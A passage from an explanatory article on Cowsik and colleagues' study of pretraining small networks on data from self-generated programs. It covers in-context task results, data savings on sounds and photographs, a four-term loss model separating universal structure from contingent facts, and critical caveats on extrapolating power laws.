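| Recall | the byte that the examples pair with a given byte |
| Sum | the sum of two bytes, wrapping around at 256 |
| Maximum | the largest input byte |
| Minimum | the smallest input byte |

With enough examples, the learner was almost always right on the first three tasks and improved on the other three. Learners trained on grammars did well on recall but made little progress on the rest. Those trained on random programs showed little sign of learning from examples.

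On the sum task, the learner first guessed common bytes and then copied earlier ones. After several confident mistakes, it spread its guesses widely. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after about eight it also got the first four right. For 100 + 200, the correct result is 300 − 256 = 44, or 00101100 in binary. The learner would get the final 1100 right after about four examples and the whole number after about eight.

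This is good evidence that the learner can pick up a rule from examples, beyond knowing which bytes are common. But short programs copy, compare and add bytes, so these tasks are much closer to the training material than speech or photographs are.

### A head start on natural data

Schmidhuber asked whether self-made tasks speed up learning on outside ones. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by training two networks on natural data until they stopped improving. Both had the same 24-million-parameter architecture, but one had already gone through self-play and the other started from random weights.

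| Data | Bytes needed from random weights | Bytes needed after self-play | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 496 million | 320 million | 35% |
| Photographs | 588 million | 421 million | 28% |

The network with the head start had a lower loss throughout training, on text as well, but the gap was much smaller by the end. Self-play mainly made the network learn faster and had less effect on its final performance.

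The comparison leaves out the computation that self-play requires. If the self-play run used the full 34 billion bytes, it processed roughly 200 times as much data as it saved on either sounds or photographs. Cowsik and colleagues reply that self-play needs to be run only once, since one trained network can serve as the starting point for many others. That could make self-play worthwhile when natural data are scarce and computing is cheap. They have not tested whether it would also help a network that has already trained on most of the available natural data, which they consider the key question.

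### Common structure and particular facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a network can learn into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in data from many sources, such as repetition, nesting and copying. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular source. A program can generate endless examples showing that an opening bracket usually has a closing one, which is universal structure, but computation alone cannot reveal the name of the French capital, which is contingent. The team therefore regards self-play as a supplement to natural data, not a replacement.

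They write the loss as a sum of four terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/F^β + C/S^γ

N is the size of the network, F the amount of contingent information it has received and S the amount of universal structure. A, B and C now stand for constants. During self-play F stays fixed, so the third term is constant and raises the floor. If S grows as a power of training time, the last term also falls as a power of training time, consistent with the measured curves.

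The team measured the falling loss and fitted the exponents, but the split into F and S is an interpretation, because nobody measured either one separately. The power law for the loss follows only because the team assumed a power law for S. Many other explanations would fit the same curves. A better test would be to predict something new, such as how much a given number of facts should lower the floor.

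Cowsik and colleagues also cautiously suggest that learning structure may account for much of the progress in ordinary training, because self-play and direct training have similar exponents. Self-play supplies only structure, while direct training also supplies facts, and the term that shrinks more slowly should eventually determine the exponent for direct training. This interpretation requires structure to accumulate at similar rates in both kinds of training, which nobody has checked, and the exponents for DNA are far apart.

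The boundary between the two parts also depends on how much text the network can read at once. With no limit, a network could in theory learn a subject's facts while reading, without changing its weights. The networks in this study could read only 4,096 bytes at a time, so some floor was unavoidable.

### Why the power law need not continue

Even if the power law held forever, the total improvement would be limited, because the loss would keep falling toward a floor without reaching it. Suppose the loss starts at 8 bits per byte, the floor is 3 and the exponent is 0.123. A thousand times as much computing lowers the loss to about 5.1 bits, and a million times lowers it to 3.9, leaving less than one bit of possible improvement. A trillion times lowers it to 3.2.

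The measurements cover only networks with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the plotting method hides any later decline. A run appears on a curve only if its loss was lower than that of every other run that used the same amount of computing or less. The curve therefore can't rise, and it would end at the last improvement if more computing stopped helping. Different points may also come from networks of different sizes or from averages over several networks, so a falling curve does not show that any single network kept improving. A network of fixed size has limited storage, so it must eventually stop improving.

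The generator may also find it increasingly hard to write useful programs. In PowerPlay, a new candidate can call any code the system has stored, so a program that would otherwise be long can be short once its parts are stored. Here, each program must be written out in full in the same 18 instructions, unless it is a small change to an earlier program. Cowsik and colleagues expect that larger networks may need a more expressive language, in which the generator can build reusable pieces of code as it learns.
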